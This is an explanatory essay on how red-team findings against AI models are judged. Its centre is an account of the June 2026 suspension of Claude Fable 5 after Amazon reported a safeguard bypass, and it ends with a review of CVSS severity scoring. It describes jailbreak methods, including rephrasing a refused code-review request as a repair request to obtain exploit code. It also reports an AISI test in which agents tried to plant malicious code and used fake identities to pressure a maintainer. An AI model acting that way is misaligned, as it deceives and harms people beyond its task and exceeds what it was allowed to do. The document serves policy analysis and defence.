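# What Evidence a Red-Team Finding Should Need Before It Forces an AI Model Offline

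## Red-team findings and what it means to take a model offline

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to learn how it fails, ideally before someone malicious does. In AI, the system is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, and testers attack it largely by typing prompts. For example, they might try to get the model to help with a cyberattack or with making a weapon, which its developer has trained it to refuse. A red-team finding is their report of what they got the model to do and how.

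Usually the developer fixes the fault without dispute. Disputes arise when the tester, or a government that has heard of the report, thinks the model is too dangerous to leave running and the developer thinks the finding is trivial. This happened in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, a model from the US company Anthropic. The model was offline for nearly three weeks.

### Who tests, and with what access

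Developers' own staff see the most because they can look inside the model, switch its protections on and off, and keep testing for as long as the release schedule allows. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also runs automated attackers against its models and repeats old attacks to check that they still fail, according to its *Safety overview* (2026) for the model GPT-6 Astra.

Developers hire outsiders too. An account from 2024, Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models*, has OpenAI recruiting dozens of paid specialists in fields from nuclear weapons to healthcare, most of whom signed non-disclosure agreements covering some details of the flaws they found. OpenAI also used firms that sell red-teaming as a service. The head of one of them, Haize Labs, told Sherwood that models need a third-party tester with no conflict of interest. OpenAI was paying Haize Labs for its work. (A third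 party, strictly, is a tester who is neither the developer nor the authority that must decide what to do about the finding. Plenty of third parties have a client.)

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before and after release. According to AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, its work with Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary on both sides, but it can involve extensive access. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its protections, internal policy guidance, and "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack some of the usual guardrails.

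Findings also come from companies that buy or resell a model, as Amazon does with Anthropic's, and from independent researchers with only an ordinary account. When Anthropic announced the return of its model in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it opened a channel for these researchers on HackerOne, a site that takes reports of security flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, reviewed the policies of 264 vendors and found that 36% offered no way to report a flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that researchers still lack a safe and reliable way to reach the companies. A finding can therefore reach a government or the press before the developer has properly examined it.

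Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort testers' access to a model by depth. With black-box access, a tester sends requests and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and some ability to retrain it. White-box access gives the tester full access to the model. Outsiders often get only black-box access, and only at the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

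Outside testers also get little time with a model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing group, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers with so little time can miss dangerous abilities. Charnock and colleagues point out that they can also overstate them, because they lack the time and context to repeat and check their tests.

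More access to a model does not always give testers better evidence about the product on sale. A customer who breaks through the public version's protections provides evidence of what the public can do. A government tester who has the protections switched off measures the model's underlying capabilities, which ordinary users may never reach. Which kind of evidence matters depends on whether the finding is about public use or underlying capability.

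### Three kinds of finding

A red-team finding may be that a safeguard fails. A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from giving harmful help, and a jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. In April 2026, AISI took six hours to find a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on a wide range of requests, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

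The claim may instead be about what the model can do, regardless of its safeguards. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety policy. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released it, with stronger safeguards. Three months later, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, two OpenAI models beat the hardest simulated network AISI had built to test hacking skill.

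Models also sometimes behave badly when nobody has asked them to. In July 2026, AISI tested seven models in a hacking exercise. In ten of the 122 runs, agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) acted against real people and organisations on the internet. One tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and set up fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes 17 of the 19 such actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. But AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. It is hard to say how much of this applies to a model as released to the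 public.

Most public disputes so far have been about bypassed safeguards, including the one described in the Amazon report that led to the Fable 5 suspension. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* recounts that an independent hacker had also claimed a jailbreak in the week of the model's launch, and that Anthropic replied it wasn't a real one. Safeguards are probably disputed more because developers often announce dangerous capabilities themselves, as OpenAI did with Astra, whereas a jailbreak is usually somebody else's claim that the developer's protections don't work.

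The pattern may not last. OpenAI reported at Astra's launch that the model stayed within its authorised scope better than its predecessor. Later that month, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The tests differ, so both results can be true, but they could easily lead to a dispute.

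### Safeguards and the ways past them

Developers layer safeguards so that no single one has to be perfect, an approach the industry calls defence in depth. They train the model to refuse certain requests and add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests or answers they classify as harmful. They also limit who gets access and monitor use to catch abuse that the other safeguards missed. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks, which has a real downside with customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

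Classifiers have difficulty separating harmful cybersecurity requests from harmless ones because attackers and defenders do many of the same things. Finding a flaw in a program, for example, is the first step to both fixing and exploiting it. Anthropic's classifiers therefore also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and users complained.

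With a margin like that, a jailbreak can succeed and still reach nothing dangerous. Anthropic calls such a jailbreak minor. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one or a few harmful tasks, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range. These distinctions are useful, but the developer sets the margin and can say afterwards that whatever the tester reached lay inside it. It would help if developers published in advance a list of what their classifiers should and should not block. Anthropic released its detailed list for Fable 5 in July 2026, after the dispute.

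The word "universal" is also used inconsistently. CNAS calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text draws forbidden answers to many different requests. In 2025 Anthropic was most concerned about universal jailbreaks that get detailed, accurate answers to most of the questions in a domain. A technique that draws out many forbidden but mostly vague answers meets the CNAS definition but not Anthropic's standard, so two people can agree on what a jailbreak did and still disagree about whether to call it universal.

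### Why the existence of a jailbreak settles nothing

A simple rule that any model with a working jailbreak goes offline would, as far as anyone can tell, apply to every model.

AISI's testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tried by December 2025, when the UK government published AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant, and it expects people to keep finding jailbreaks, probably including universal ones. CNAS explains that models learn the boundary between what to answer and what to refuse from examples, and the boundary has gaps because the examples never cover every possible wording. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved mathematically that no finite set of guardrails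 can hold against every adversarial prompt.

Vassilev's theorem guarantees that a gap exists, but the time an attacker needs to find it varies greatly between models. AISI compared two systems released six months apart, both with safeguards against biological misuse. An expert broke one in ten minutes with a trick that was already public, while the other took more than seven hours and a new technique. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models attacked under identical conditions. None of the group's attacks broke Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000.

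These figures go out of date quickly. In January 2026, Anthropic reported a defence that had survived more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak. The next month, AISI published an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks in well-defended systems. CNAS reports that AISI jailbroke Fable 5 itself within hours for single exchanges and within days for longer agent tasks.

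Anthropic has an obvious interest in arguing that a jailbreak alone is no reason to act. On the day it took Fable 5 offline, it wrote that suspending models over narrow jailbreaks "would essentially halt all new model deployments". But AISI has no model to sell, and its results support the same conclusion. The argument is enough to reject a rule that any jailbreak justifies taking a model offline, but it doesn't settle whether this particular jailbreak does. A technique that unlocks a single task could still be very serious if the task is harmful enough.

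### What "offline" can mean

Fable 5 and similar models run on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. Users send requests over the internet and don't have a copy of the model, so the developer can stop serving it at any time. A suspension is a temporary stop while somebody examines a finding or fixes the fault, and a withdrawal is a permanent stop.

A developer or a government can also, in principle, cut off only some users. The June 2026 order barred only foreign nationals from Fable 5, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it shut out everyone. The milder responses that CNAS lists are patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly, and restricting access to people who have proved their identity. Even a patch, which keeps the model online, reduces users' access to it. The classifier that Anthropic trained to block the technique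 in Amazon's report also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, and each blocked request goes to a weaker model.

None of these options works once a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, have been released. Anyone who downloads them can copy them and run the model at home. AISI found that users can cheaply remove the training that makes the model refuse requests and disable the other safeguards, and the developer can't patch a jailbreak in a model that it no longer hosts. If a government ordered the download page closed, existing copies would still work. China has embraced these open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A red-team finding can keep such a model out of people's hands only if it comes before the release.

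The developer can still take a hosted model offline, but people may disagree about whether a finding justifies it. Suppose a tester reports that a jailbreak gets a popular model to write working attack code. People could dispute how much damage the code could do, which severity scales are meant to quantify, and whether the jailbreak works every time or worked once in fifty attempts. They could also dispute how much the code adds to what an attacker could already do with a search engine and free tools, and whether a rival's model writing the same code on request excuses this one. Even then, they would have to settle how sure anyone must be of the answers before cutting off millions of users. They would also have to settle who decides, since the developer has a commercial interest in keeping the model online and the tester has an interest in defending the finding.

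## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026, and took it offline that Friday night under an order from the US Commerce Department. The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got past one of the model's safeguards. Anthropic thought the finding was minor and the administration thought it was serious. Most of the evidence that could show who was right is still private.

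### The release

Fable 5 is the public version of a Mythos model that Anthropic considers too dangerous to release to the public. Mythos models can find unknown flaws in software and chain them into a complete attack without human help. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that when the first Mythos model appeared in April, Anthropic gave it to 12 American technology and financial firms, and later to about 40 more software companies. This programme, called Project Glasswing, let the firms repair their own systems before attackers had anything similar.

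On June 9 a small group of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, and everyone else got Fable 5, the same model with far stronger safeguards. Anthropic had doubled the staff working on those safeguards in the month before launch. Its launch announcement called the safeguards robust enough for a general release but admitted that they were stricter than ideal.

The US government, AISI and several private groups tested Fable before the launch. It's less clear whether the government approved the release. Anthropic says it received explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to the company said only that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and the government had not objected. An administration official complained that Anthropic knew somebody could jailbreak Fable and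 released it anyway. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected some jailbreaks to succeed.

Relations were already bad. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Then, a couple of weeks before the Amazon report, officials threatened Anthropic with export controls, the rules that limit which technology may go to foreigners. They had learned that a foreign telecoms company with suspected ties to China had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic says it cut the company off quickly when asked. (Some news reports named SK Telecom of South Korea, which denied any link to China.)

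According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. So some officials may have already wanted the order, and Amazon's report may have given them an occasion for it.

### Amazon's report and how it reached the government

Amazon's researchers found that Fable declined to review code for security flaws but complied with an ordinary request to repair the same code, and that in one case it produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

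Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to its models through its cloud business. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon told Anthropic about the finding promptly. The government learned of it on Thursday, June 11, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but also stressed that the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies, were a worry.

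Axios describes Amazon's disclosure as more deliberate, reporting that the company called officials on Thursday night to share the report as a national security threat. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Axios doesn't name them or say what they had found. If they had tested Fable themselves, the government had more evidence than anyone has made public, but they may only have been repeating what they had heard from Amazon, which would have added no new evidence.

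It is also unclear why Amazon was testing Fable. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, could not establish whether the White House had requested the tests or Amazon had decided to run them itself. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details. If the government did ask for the tests, it both commissioned the finding and judged it.

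### June 12

Accounts of the Friday differ on how much warning Anthropic had. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early in the day trying to get the company to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time giving it 90 minutes to take Fable and Mythos down because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

The accounts also differ on what the government asked for. The Anthropic source described a demand to take the models down. Herrera and Nolan described a demand to fix the jailbreak or remove the models, as did David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump. The difference hardly matters, because the deadline was 90 minutes and Anthropic and the government later needed more than two weeks to agree on a fix.

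Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent part of the day on the phone with officials. The company argued that the jailbreak was simple and revealed no flaw in Fable's safety systems, and that other models would do the same thing. According to Politico, Bessent told Amodei during one call that Amodei was making a bad decision.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic, because American export law treats giving them controlled technology as an export. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

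Reporters who saw the letter describe its reasoning differently. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg's story, carried by News Times (2026), reports that he cited the relevant laws but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. These accounts could both be accurate if Lutnick named a danger but offered no evidence for it. Anthropic said that night that the letter contained no specifics and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The company had seen a report that it believed was behind the order, though this was partly a guess.

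Anthropic couldn't tell its American users from the rest, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut everyone out of both models, although Americans could in principle have kept using them. Officials apparently intended this. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, Amodei realised after reading the letter that the models would have to go offline and phoned Lutnick, who replied that this was the goal.

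### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's main evidence is a comparison with other models. The company took the flaws in Amazon's report and checked whether less capable models could find them too. It says that many could, and names its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It also tried to reproduce the one case in which Fable had written code to exploit a flaw. Every model it tested managed this, including:

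- Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8
- OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5
- Kimi K2.7.

Anthropic concludes that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. In its view Amazon had reached only into the classifiers' safety margin.

The result for the exploit is quite strong. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, and if Haiku 4.5 can write the same demonstration, an attacker gained very little by getting it from Fable. The result for finding flaws is a bit weaker, because "many" models doesn't rule out others that missed some of the flaws. Anthropic also didn't publish the prompts, the number of attempts or how often each model succeeded.

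A bigger limitation is the code that Amazon used. Some of it was open-source software with publicly catalogued flaws, and the rest was new code in which the researchers had planted flaws. Testing on known flaws is sensible because the testers know the right answers, but it can't show whether Amazon's technique unlocks the ability that people fear in Mythos, which is finding flaws that nobody knows about. Anthropic's comparison has the same limitation. When a weak model finds a flaw, it shows that the flaw was easy to find, but not what Fable would have done, given the same request, with a program whose flaws only Mythos can find.

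Somebody could test this by trying the technique on code on which the weaker models fail. Anthropic may well have done so, given how firmly it rules out any Mythos-level ability, but it has published results only for the flaws in Amazon's report.

### Moussouris's review

Before the order came, Anthropic privately sent the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She created Microsoft's and the Pentagon's first programmes for paying people who report security flaws, and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Anthropic is not paying her, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes on a software blog.

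*The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris's post for Luta Security, is the most detailed public account of what Amazon did. Amazon's researchers gave the same code to Fable 5, Mythos and Opus. After a model repaired the code, they took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether the repair works. Moussouris argues that defenders do this every day when they find a flaw, fix it and check the fix, and that a model that wouldn't help would be much less useful to them. On this view, Amazon had not bypassed a safeguard, because the request was defensive.

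Anthropic doesn't go that far. It calls the technique a bypass, though a harmless one, because the safety margin includes some routine defensive work. Moussouris describes the code that Fable produced as scripts that test patches, while Anthropic describes it as code that shows how to exploit a flaw. These could be the same thing, because a common way to test a patch is to attack the program and see whether the attack still works. Calling the work defensive is difficult because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker who asks for a repair also learns where the flaw is.

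Moussouris, whom Anthropic chose, appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. Her post describes reading it but doesn't mention any tests of her own, so she is a good source on what Amazon's researchers did but a less certain one on what Fable might do for someone with worse intentions. Other security experts, including those who signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls, had to argue without having seen the report.

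### The administration's case

The fullest public statement of the government's side is a post Sacks put on X the day after the shutdown. Sacks, formerly the administration's AI and crypto czar, now co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way through the guardrails that separate Fable from the cyber abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order after Amodei refused. Sacks rejected Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak was minor, arguing that Anthropic had itself wanted Mythos regulated as a cyberweapon and that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious. He also denied any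 connection with the Pentagon dispute.

Sacks presented this account as what he believed after talking with people inside and outside government. The post is therefore a second-hand summary, and it contains no technical evidence. The argument about cyberweapons also depends on the assumption that Amazon's technique gave access to what makes Mythos dangerous, which Anthropic denies.

Sources also disagree about whether Amodei refused to act. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's initial position was that the issue wasn't real and the company would do nothing about it. In the same article, a source close to Anthropic says the company did not refuse to resolve the issue.

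The government may have better evidence than Sacks offered. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it became clear the issue needed attention. The official didn't say what the tests showed, or whether they came before the order. If they did, the government had little time to run them, because the letter went out about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent.

In July a member of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, what had prompted the order. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler replied that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said that this is the job of CAISI, elsewhere in the department, and that the government makes its own assessments of leading models. His answers do not establish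 that anyone in government had tried Amazon's technique by the evening of June 12.

Kessler's answer suggests that officials were worried about the model as a whole, and that the jailbreak was only part of their concern. An administration official had similarly told Axios in June that the government didn't consider other companies' models a national security threat because none of them reached the level of Mythos. On this view, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models doesn't address the concern. GPT-5.5 may find the same flaws, but bypassing its safeguards wouldn't give anyone access to a model as capable as Mythos.

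### The reports of Chinese access

The order may also have had a cause unrelated to Amazon. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti couldn't establish which group this was, how it got in or how the White House knew. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the export controls, and that it doesn't allow anyone to use its products from inside China.

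Nolan describes the same outlet's reporting differently, as a suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak that Amazon discovered. That would be much stronger evidence against Fable, since it would mean somebody was exploiting the flaw within days of the launch. Access to Mythos by some other route would not be evidence about Fable's safeguards, and no fix to Fable could have prevented it. Nobody has confirmed either version.

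### The fix and the return

Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington that weekend and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

The Commerce Department made its first concession on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter in which Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5 stayed offline, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if officials cared more about who was using the model than about what it would refuse. Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the chance that the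 models would end up with the wrong people, and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Axios noted that it wasn't clear exactly how Anthropic had addressed the jailbreaking concerns.

Lutnick's department lifted the remaining controls 18 days after the shutdown, on the evening of June 30, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable returned the next day.

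By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest Fable may give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic gave no figure for reworded versions of the technique, which a determined attacker would try next.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. The second prediction looks right, because the classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests, although Anthropic hasn't said how many more.

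It is unclear how much security the new classifier added. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, a weaker model and one of the models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests, so a blocked user may still get much the same help with code like Amazon's. The classifier would matter more for difficult code, where Fable might find something that Opus would miss, but nobody has published a test of that case.

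Amy Herzog, the security chief of Amazon's cloud business, wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that its red team had helped improve Fable's protections and that the model now gave adversaries no significant new capabilities. She didn't mention the original report or how serious Amazon had thought it was.

Accounts differ on how the government judged the fix. A US official told Axios that Anthropic came to Washington wanting to prove that it had already resolved everything. According to the official, CAISI and the NSA told the company that its changes weren't good enough, Anthropic made more, and the heads of the various agencies gradually approved them. Anthropic doesn't mention a rejected version. It says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts may be true, since testers could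 admire a model's safeguards overall and still reject a particular patch. But if CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is harder to see why the model had to go offline.

The suspension may have ended for reasons other than the classifier. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. In mid-June, one source familiar with the administration's thinking had told Axios that a change of attitude from Anthropic might be enough if perfect resistance to jailbreaks was impossible.

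### What nobody published

Amazon's report has never been made public. Outsiders know it through Moussouris's description, Anthropic's two statements and remarks by unnamed officials, all of whom had taken a side in the dispute. Without the report, independent researchers can't repeat the experiment or try the technique on harder code.

The government hasn't published its tests either. It hasn't said who ran them, when, or whether they covered any model besides Anthropic's. The public knows about CAISI's assessment of the old safeguards only from a clause in a company announcement, and about the objections that CAISI and the NSA reportedly raised to the first fixes only from an anonymous official.

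Just Security, which covers national security law, noted that the administration had also not publicised the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. The public learned what was in Lutnick's letters because reporters obtained copies. Anthropic has been more open, but it has not released the data behind its comparison of models. In its post announcing Fable's return, Anthropic complains that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and outlines a severity scale that it had already started drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

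## How software security scores the severity of a flaw

Ordinary software flaws have long had a shared severity scale of the kind that Anthropic found missing for jailbreaks. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores each flaw from 0 to 10, and companies and governments use the score to help decide what to fix first. FIRST, the US non-profit that maintains CVSS, warns against setting those priorities by the score alone. Many organisations did so anyway, and US federal agencies are now moving to rules that take other facts into account.

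### Scoring one flaw

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) sorts its questions, called metrics, into four groups. Base metrics describe the flaw itself, wherever the software runs. Threat metrics cover what changes over time, such as whether attackers already use the flaw. Environmental metrics adjust the score to one organisation's systems, and supplemental metrics add context without changing the score.

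The software's vendor or a security analyst usually fills in the base metrics. The organisations that run the software are supposed to add the threat and environmental metrics, because they know best what depends on the software. If they leave these blank, the score is calculated using worst-case values. Public databases typically give only the base score, so most people see a worst-case score.

Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021, shows how the base metrics work. It was in Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to keep a log of events. An attacker who got a program to log a specially written line of text could make the program fetch and run the attacker's code.

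| Base metric | What the analyst decides | Log4Shell |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Whether the attacker can strike across a network, or needs to be on a neighbouring network, on the machine or physically beside it | Network |
| Attack Complexity | Whether the attacker must get round extra defences built into the system | Low |
| Attack Requirements | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's full control, so that the attack may work only occasionally | None |
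| Privileges Required | What kind of account the attacker needs beforehand | None |
| User Interaction | Whether another person must do something, such as open a file | None |
| Impact on the vulnerable system (three metrics) | How far the attacker can read its data, alter it and stop the system working | High for all three |
| Impact on subsequent systems (three metrics) | How far the attacker can do the same to other systems connected to it | High for all three |

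The analyst writes the answers as a line of abbreviations called a vector. For example, AV:N means that the Attack Vector is Network. An online calculator turns the vector into a score, here 10.0, the maximum. Log4Shell also scored 10.0 under the previous version, 3.1, according to Kaspersky's *All about CVSS*. A flaw in Confluence, a program for sharing documents at work, has the same vector except that the harm doesn't spread to other systems. The online guide *v3.1 vs v4.0* gives its score as 9.3.

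Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 count as Low, 4.0 to 6.9 as Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as High and 9.0 or more as Critical. A score of 0 means no severity.

Earlier versions of CVSS gave each answer a numerical weight and put the weights through a formula, which critics found odd and poorly justified. NIST compared the formula's results with the opinions of the experts who maintain CVSS and found that they differed by an average of only 0.13 points. FIRST dropped the formula for version 4.0. It sorted the possible vectors into groups, had experts rank the groups by severity, and spread the ranking over the scale (FIRST, *CVSS v4.0 User Guide*, 2023). The score is therefore an orderly summary of expert opinion, and a 10 does not imply twice the damage of a 5.

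### Severity and risk

Severity is how much harm a flaw could cause if someone exploited it. Risk also depends on how likely someone is to exploit it and what the victim stands to lose. A flaw that gives an attacker full control of a program is severe, but it poses no risk if nobody runs the program. A less severe flaw in a hospital's patient records system may need fixing immediately if criminals are already exploiting it.

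FIRST states that base scores measure severity, not risk, and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gives the same warning in *Vulnerability Metrics*. CVSS excludes factors that matter in deciding what to do, such as the number of customers affected, the money at stake and the danger to life.

People still use the base score as a measure of risk, perhaps because it is free and readily available. The US government encouraged this. In 2019 its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal agencies to fix flaws rated High or Critical on systems open to the internet, according to Bright Defense's *CISA BOD 26-04 Accelerates Federal Patching*. Such a rule works well only if different people give the same flaw roughly the same score and attackers tend to use the flaws with high scores, and researchers have tested both conditions.

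### Do trained people agree on the score?

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 people who score flaws with CVSS. Each person used version 3.1 to score four of eight flaws from written descriptions.

Raters disagreed most about a metric called Scope, which records whether the damage spreads beyond the faulty component. For each flaw used to test it, about 60% of the raters answered no and 40% yes. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Raters also split about 70 to 30 over whether a flaw in Google Chrome allowed an attack across the network or only on the victim's own machine. Either answer is understandable because the malicious web page comes from the internet but does its damage locally.

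Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed their severity rating for at least one of the two. The share who changed their rating was lower for individual flaws, ranging from about a third to just over half.

Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to how well people scored. Those who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them.

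These figures probably overstate the disagreement over an average flaw, because the researchers chose metrics that experts had called difficult. But Wunder and colleagues also summarise an earlier survey by Holm and Afridi in which most of the flaws were chosen at random, and 38% of its ratings still differed in severity from the official database's.

FIRST has since changed some of the worst questions. Version 4.0 drops Scope and has raters score the harm to other systems separately. It also settles whether a victim's visit to a web page that attackers have secretly altered counts as user interaction. Only 58% of the raters thought it did, and FIRST now gives most such cases as an example of "passive" interaction. The clearer questions should help raters who read the instructions.

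About 85% of the participants found CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful. Both views make sense if they use the score as a rough guide or to start a conversation. The inconsistency does more harm when a rule depends on the score, because one doubtful answer can move a flaw from Medium to High and decide whether anyone has to act.

### Do high scores predict attacks?

In *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, Allodi and Massacci (2013) borrowed the case-control study, a method that doctors used in the 1950s to link smoking with lung cancer. In medicine, researchers start with people who have a disease and compare them with similar people who don't. Allodi and Massacci's cases were 1,277 flaws that attackers had exploited, according to the records of the security company Symantec. They compared these with random samples from the 49,599 flaws in the NVD, matched to the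 cases by the kind of damage the flaws allowed.

About 92% of the exploited flaws in the matched samples had a medium or high score (6 or more in this study), but so did about 76% of the flaws that did not appear in Symantec's records. A low score was therefore mildly reassuring, while a high score was very weak evidence of exploitation. A stricter cut-off of 9 would have missed 52% of all the exploited flaws. The journal version, *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (Allodi and Massacci, 2014), concluded that fixing flaws because of a high score was no better than choosing them at random.

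Evidence about attackers worked much better. Criminals sell exploit kits, which are packages of ready-made attacks, and Symantec had seen real attacks on 76% of the flaws in those kits. The figure was 4% for flaws that had published demonstration code but were not in a kit, and 2% for the rest. A red-team finding resembles demonstration code because it shows that an attack is possible but not whether anyone will carry it out.

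Symantec's products mostly catch attacks on the general public, so the study might have missed a flaw that spies used against a single ministry. It also used scores from a much older version of CVSS. The result is a reason for organisations not to treat a high score as a sign that an attack is coming, but it isn't really a criticism of CVSS as a measure of severity, since FIRST doesn't offer the base score as a forecast.

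### Adding likelihood and naming an action

FIRST now also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model that estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days. The model is trained on past attacks, and FIRST updates the estimates daily. A flaw can have a Critical CVSS score and an EPSS probability below 1%, because CVSS rates the damage an attack could do, while EPSS estimates how likely an attack is.

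CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which dates from 2021, lists only flaws that attackers have already used. This is strong evidence, but it comes too late to protect the first victims.

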